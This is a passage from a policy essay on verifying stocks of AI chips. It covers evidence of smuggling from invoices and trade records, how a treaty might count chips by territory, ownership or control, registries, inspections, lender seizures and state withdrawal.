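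The government also plans to charge operators for all the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. That would make an empty data center a more expensive cover for smuggling, but probably not by enough to deter smugglers. A smuggler could even run heaters to imitate busy servers. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 30 megawatts of heating would cost about $26 million a year, while 18,000 H100s at $25,000 each are worth $450 million.

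### What tax, customs and tender records have revealed

Chinese tax invoices revealed servers that a company had not publicly described in detail. Sharetronic, which sells and rents out AI servers, sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen in May and June 2025 for $92 million. Bloomberg found the sales in invoices recorded with China's tax authority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Sharetronic had sent redacted versions to a credit agency because it was offering servers as collateral for loans. Most of the documents described the servers only generally, but two invoices named the models.

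The Super Micro model supports eight H100s or H200s. The Dell model can hold several kinds of AI chip, including Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China. All of these chips were under US export controls at the time. At eight chips each, the 308 servers would contain 2,464. The servers averaged about $299,000 each, which is plausible for H100s. But a parent company and its subsidiary can set any price they like, so the price doesn't prove which chips were inside.

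Sharetronic says it obtained all its equipment through legal channels and has no business relationship with Super Micro. Dell says it has no record of the alleged sales. The invoices don't show where Sharetronic got the servers, so they can't settle the matter. Gigabyte traced a serial number in the Shanghai loan filings to a Malaysian customer, but a model name can't identify a particular machine because it applies to thousands. Adding Sharetronic's purchases to its subsidiary's would also count the same 308 servers twice.

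Tender records, in which public bodies announce their purchases, are often more specific. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, usually as part of much larger contracts. In Asian trade data, it found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 each, that would be about 450 chips, or a thousandth of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, and it believes the real total is much higher. Its findings are good evidence that restricted chips reach China, but we can learn very little from them about how many.

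Some of the high-value trade records that C4ADS found had suspiciously round values and no weight or freight cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Chips may also cross borders several times for testing before anyone installs them, which inflates shipment totals.

A search of trade records for servers can miss those falsely declared as something else. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12 million, that had been declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

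Outsiders can look for discrepancies between two countries' trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $350,000 per server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 9,100 servers with 73,000 chips. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, but the gap doesn't prove it. China may be counting servers that were made in Malaysia but arrived through another country, or that only passed through a Malaysian free-trade zone. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips.

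Investigators can learn more by combining several kinds of record. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* used shipment records, company documents and supply contracts to trace the business of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist. Its American subsidiary, Aivres, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Other Inspur subsidiaries supplied a manufacturer in Malaysia, which shipped expensive, unlabelled servers to Maginfra, a company in China. Chinese procurement records showed that Maginfra had sold powerful computers to universities and state-owned companies. Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. The records connect the companies well, but without serial numbers they can't prove that any particular server made the whole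 journey.

### Liens, users and repeated machines

Outsiders can't use power or customs data to find out who has a lien on a server, because pledging it to a second bank doesn't change how much electricity it uses or move it across a border. Sharetronic's invoices came to light because the company wanted to borrow, but they don't show whether another lender already had a claim on the servers.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell who controls a chip's use, even at well-known companies. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Google owns far more, and outsiders don't know how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. A power meter in Johor would help even less, because its reading would be the same whether the customer was in Singapore or Shanghai.

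These methods also can't show whether two companies are counting the same machines. CoreWeave reported 850 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, one of its customers, reported 1.9 gigawatts. If both measured power in the same way, their combined capacity was between 1.9 and 2.75 gigawatts, depending on how much of CoreWeave's capacity OpenAI was renting. The rental contract could narrow that range, but only lists of identifiers would show which machines were in both figures.

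## How could states check each other's declared stocks?

Several groups of researchers have proposed ways for states to check each other's declarations of AI chips. Most of these proposals would limit AI training, the process that produces a model, by monitoring the chips used for it. The states would all need to trust an initial list of existing chips, because a forbidden project could use chips missing from it.

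### Why hidden chips matter more than invented ones

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A state with hidden H100s could reach that limit in:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

These times are for chips running at 8-bit precision and half their top speed. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so a register that was 99.9% complete would leave out about 20,000. A state that had all of the missing chips in one place could cross the limit in about 14 hours. A register that accurate would satisfy a lender but could be useless for this treaty.

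Invented chips are less dangerous because they can't train anything, and inspectors can ask to see them. A state might still gain from inventing some if the treaty limited each state to a share of its declared stock. For example, if every state had to halve its stock, one with 100,000 chips could declare 140,000 and keep 70,000 instead of 50,000.

A small hidden stock could also make declared chips more dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that violators might do forbidden research on small secret clusters, then use large monitored ones for the heavy training. Inspectors who saw only the training would have to recognise new methods from the secret research in what looked like permitted work.

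### Four designs

The draft treaty is one of four detailed designs. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and Scher and Thiergart list dozens of mechanisms and rate how feasible each one is. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry of chip supply and a record of each chip's later owners. The designs differ most in how they would find old chips and how much they could miss:

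| Design | What someone must declare | Who checks | How they would find chips made earlier | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Large-scale uses of AI chips | States, using jointly vetted devices, staff and intelligence agencies | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Projects too small to use thousands of chips for months |
| Scher and Thiergart | Data centers, and each chip's owner and location | International inspectors | Self-reporting, whistleblowers and intelligence | Too few chips to finish a banned training run in a reasonable time |
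| Scher and colleagues | Every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents | An international technical body, plus the US and China separately | Sales records, compulsory reports, interviews and searches | Groups of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip production and sales, then changes of owner | An international body or national regulators | No clear method, since the record starts at the factory | No figure given |

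Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it, so a state that cheated would have to get past all six. But nobody can install a sensor in a data center they don't know about, so the search for hidden chips would probably depend mostly on people. Whistleblower programs and interviews need the least preparation, while the hardware layers need much more research.

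Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations, and inspections that count chips by their identifiers, as highly feasible within a year. Locating chips by signal delay gets the same rating but would take two to four years. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want verification to make cheating much harder, for instance by making a banned training run take over 100 times as long. By that standard, verification could miss a few chips if a run that normally takes three months would take more than 25 years on them.

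The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather most AI chips into monitored sites. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move. Owners would keep title to their chips and use them remotely. The treaty text sets a very ambitious deadline of 120 days for states to find and gather every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. An appendix allows up to two years for the smallest groups, which seems more realistic.

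Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that auditors compare factory logs with customs papers and large buyers' purchases, sometimes in surprise audits. This should work well for new chips. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that this one includes no method for finding hidden data centers. Koopmanschap also worked on the Al Ramiah paper.

States could try parts of these designs before they agree on a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that checks on exported chips would be useful practice. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US and China could begin with confidential yearly disclosures of the location and capacity of their data centers.

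### How large a cluster could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. If states track all new chips from the factory, the search only has to succeed once, when the treaty begins. But the search gets much harder as clusters get smaller.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on such a small building. In one test, a program for detecting data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

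Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. If a state is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a state might not need the public electricity grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of reactors on some aircraft carriers.

Sales records can also help limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to named companies. (They call the units chips, but the totals match Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents.) They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

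That limit is weaker than it looks, because known companies can also hide chips. A government could order a well-known company to move some of its chips to a secret site, and the sales records would still show the right owner. Epoch AI has identified data centers holding about 15% of the 20.2 million, although it looked only for large ones. But many of the million untraced units probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

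When intelligence points to a suspicious building, inspectors have to go inside to check for hidden chips. The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year. If 200 buildings looked equally suspicious and one contained hidden chips, 20 inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it.

A bigger problem is that the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the US and China, must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. That rule is better because, on a council of two, both members would have to object to block an inspection.

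### Whose total includes the 10,000 chips?

Suppose again that the special-purpose company in the Malaysian example is Irish, the AI developer German and the bank Japanese. A treaty could count the 10,000 chips by territory, ownership or control of use, but each method leaves a way around a national limit. Suppose the limit is 50,000 chips per country, and Germany already has 50,000 at home that German companies own and use.

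| Rule | Who counts the 10,000 chips | How to get around the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia | Rent chips in another country |
| Ownership | Ireland | Transfer title to a company in another country |
| Control of use | Germany | Rent through a company in another country |

Under the territory rule, Germany is within its limit even though its companies use 60,000 chips.

The ownership rule is even easier to evade. The Irish company could transfer title to a company in a country outside the treaty, and 10,000 chips would drop out of the declared total in an afternoon without moving. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because Irish inspectors have no automatic right to enter a building in Malaysia.

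Under the control rule, Germany has 60,000 chips and breaks its limit. The developer could rent through a subsidiary in a country that is well below its own limit, or let its contract lapse just before the reporting date and renew it afterwards. Nobody would count idle chips unless the treaty assigned them to someone.

Japan counts nothing under any of these rules, because a lien gives the bank neither title nor use while the borrower keeps paying.

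The best rule is probably still for each state to declare the chips on its territory, as long as it also lists the chips that its companies own, finance or rent abroad. Inspectors could check these lists against the host country's declaration. If Irish, Japanese and German companies each reported the same 10,000 chips at a site where Malaysia had declared 8,000, inspectors would know to visit that site. To hide the difference, Malaysia would need the help of companies in all three countries.

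The draft treaty makes each state responsible for chips "within their jurisdiction". Governments have jurisdiction over their territory but also claim some authority over their companies abroad, so Malaysia and Ireland could both register the chips, or each could leave them to the other. The treaty would be clearer if it required each state to declare the chips in its territory.

A treaty would need a rule for which state declares the chips in places such as a military base on foreign soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections in a state's territory and in any other place under its "jurisdiction or control". An AI treaty could similarly require the state that runs a base to declare the chips there and the host country to leave them out of its own declaration.

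### When a lender seizes the chips

Suppose the Irish company stops paying and the Japanese bank wants to take the chips to Japan, where it has a buyer. Under the draft treaty, this would happen roughly as follows:

1. The bank takes legal control of the chips in Malaysia. Malaysia's register probably doesn't change, because the required entries don't include owners or lenders.
2. The bank asks to move the chips. The technical body must receive at least 14 days' notice and approve the move. There is an exception for emergencies, but it covers safety and security, not unpaid loans.
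3. Malaysia and Japan agree on the route and on who will guard the chips. Inspectors may watch the transfer.
4. The chips arrive and Japan confirms the serial numbers. Malaysia's total falls by 10,000 and Japan's rises by 10,000.

If the treaty limits each country to 50,000 chips and Japan already has 45,000, the move would put Japan 5,000 over its limit. The technical body should refuse it, and the bank would have to sell the chips in Malaysia or another country with room. Selling to a buyer outside the treaty would be even harder, because under the draft the technical body would refuse such sales by default. With fewer possible buyers, the chips are worth less as collateral, so lenders would probably charge more for loans against them.

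A bank that wants its money back quickly may prefer to sell the chips in small lots. If the 10,000 chips were H100s, it could sell 625 lots of 16, each just small enough to escape monitoring. The draft forbids states to split up clusters to avoid monitoring and requires approval for every transfer, so the technical body could stop the sales, but it would have to notice that hundreds of them came from the same bank.

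A seizure could also reveal double pledging. If two banks asked to move servers with the same serial numbers, the technical body would see the conflict immediately, though both banks would already have made their loans.

Loan contracts and national laws would have to account for these rules. A court could let the bank take title at once but forbid it to move the chips until the technical body approved. Otherwise, a bank could put Malaysia in breach of the treaty by obeying a Malaysian court order.

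### A register that follows each chip

The draft treaty's registers would show each state's stock only at intervals. A life-cycle registry would instead record each event as it happens, and ask a second party to confirm it:

| Event | Who reports it | Who confirms it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chipmaker | Inspectors at the factory | The chip gets an entry and an identifier |
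| Sale | Seller | Buyer | Owner |
| Lease | Owner | Tenant | User and end date |
| Pledge | Lender | Borrower | Lien and its rank |
| Move | Operator | The states of departure and arrival | Location |
| Destruction | Owner | Inspectors who watch it | The entry closes but stays on file |

Al Ramiah and colleagues would register each chip at manufacture and then record its owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. Their list does not include leases and liens, but recording these could also help a treaty body, because tenants and lenders have money at stake and may notice mistakes that an inspector would miss. For example, a lender would complain if an operator reported the destruction of chips that secured its loan.

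Closed entries should stay on file so that nobody can give a destroyed chip's identity to another chip. The draft treaty also forbids salvaging or reselling parts from scrapped chips without permission, which would make it harder to assemble an unregistered server from those parts.

An old chip would need a different first entry in the registry. Inspectors could record where they found it, then ask its maker who bought it. If the maker sold it to a company in another country, the chip might have been smuggled, or it might have had several owners. The registry should accept the chip and mark its history as incomplete, because a state that expects to be punished for every missing invoice has good reason not to declare some of its chips.

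A registry of this kind could also draw up a material balance for the whole world, in which chips made minus chips destroyed should equal the chips on all states' registers. The balance would be accurate for chips made after the treaty, because inspectors would be in the factories, but much less accurate for older chips.

### Who could read the register?

Chip locations are sensitive, especially at military sites. The draft treaty requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the US and China. Malaysia would therefore reveal all its declared sites to both countries, and the clause gives it no similar right to information about their sites.

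The draft also allows states to attack AI hardware as a last resort to stop another state from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating chips in a few places makes them easier to disable, and they consider this a useful deterrent. But the register then also serves as a list of targets, which gives a defence ministry a strong reason to keep some chips off it.

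A state can protect the locations of its chips by giving other states only a hash of each entry in its declaration, which locks the entry without revealing it. The state adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, so that others can't guess the contents. Inspectors pick some entries at random, and the state reveals those and lets the inspectors visit the sites. Other states learn how many chips it has declared but not where most of them are.

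With locked entries, two states could declare the same chip without anyone noticing, because different random numbers would produce different hashes. To detect this, the states would have to compare identifiers separately, for example through private set intersection. Each round of inspections would also reveal more locations.

The US and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in START I, their 1991 nuclear arms treaty, by exchanging the coordinates of their weapons sites under a classified agreement, which kept the locations from the public.

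Companies mostly need protection from competitors. Letting each reader see only the entries they need would provide most of that protection, and the public could see only national totals. The registry's staff would still see much of the data, so states would need to vet them and record every search they make.

### Would states accept the inspections?

Companies and armed forces may refuse to let foreigners into buildings where they keep their most valuable models. Inspectors could instead stay outside a data center and check everything that goes in or out. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stood outside former missile factories and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles that left, but could not enter the buildings. Scher and Thiergart rate such checks at data centers as highly feasible within two years. The checks would reveal chips leaving the site but not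 what the chips inside compute.

Checking what the chips compute is more intrusive. The draft treaty lets sensitive sites have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by inspectors. If inspectors can't verify that a site's AI hardware complies with the rules, the operator must switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. A military is unlikely to accept that for chips it relies on. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

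### Are old chips worth finding?

Scher and colleagues argue that chips made before the treaty still matter, even though new chips may soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A thousand hidden H100s can do the same work whether the world has 20 million or 200 million.

Hidden chips could become more dangerous with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips could train a model two years from now that would take 90,000 today. The draft treaty therefore restricts both chips and research on such methods. If the research restrictions failed, states would have to keep lowering the minimum size of cluster they monitor, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

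### What about chips made at home?

A registry that relied on Nvidia's sales records would miss chips that a state designs and makes for itself, and China already makes some. The draft treaty would put monitors in the factories and halt AI chip production wherever monitoring was impossible.

Building a secret factory for advanced chips would be very hard. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could secretly make the most advanced AI chips today. They expect that even if simpler factories became good enough, those factories would still be easier to find than a hidden data center large enough to matter.

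A more immediate problem is that outsiders can't measure the past output of known factories, as the conflicting estimates for Huawei's chips show. Inspectors who arrived in 2027 could count new chips as they left the factory, but for earlier years they would depend on the company's records.

### What if a state leaves?

A state could join the treaty, build up a large stock of chips under monitoring and then withdraw. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state would have to hand over or destroy its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other states could still act against it after it left.

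A state determined to break out would probably ignore these duties. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb despite the threat of sanctions. Other states would at least know from the register how many declared chips the departing state had on its last day as a member, and where they were. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let the US and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or placing important hardware in third countries. Either would require a state to give another government power over its computers before any dispute began.

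Withdrawal would also affect foreign owners and lenders. If Malaysia left, the 10,000 chips would have to leave the country or be destroyed, and the Japanese bank could lose its collateral, even though neither it nor the Irish company had broken any rules. A treaty could reduce that risk by letting foreign owners move their chips to another member state during the notice period, if that state had room under its limit.
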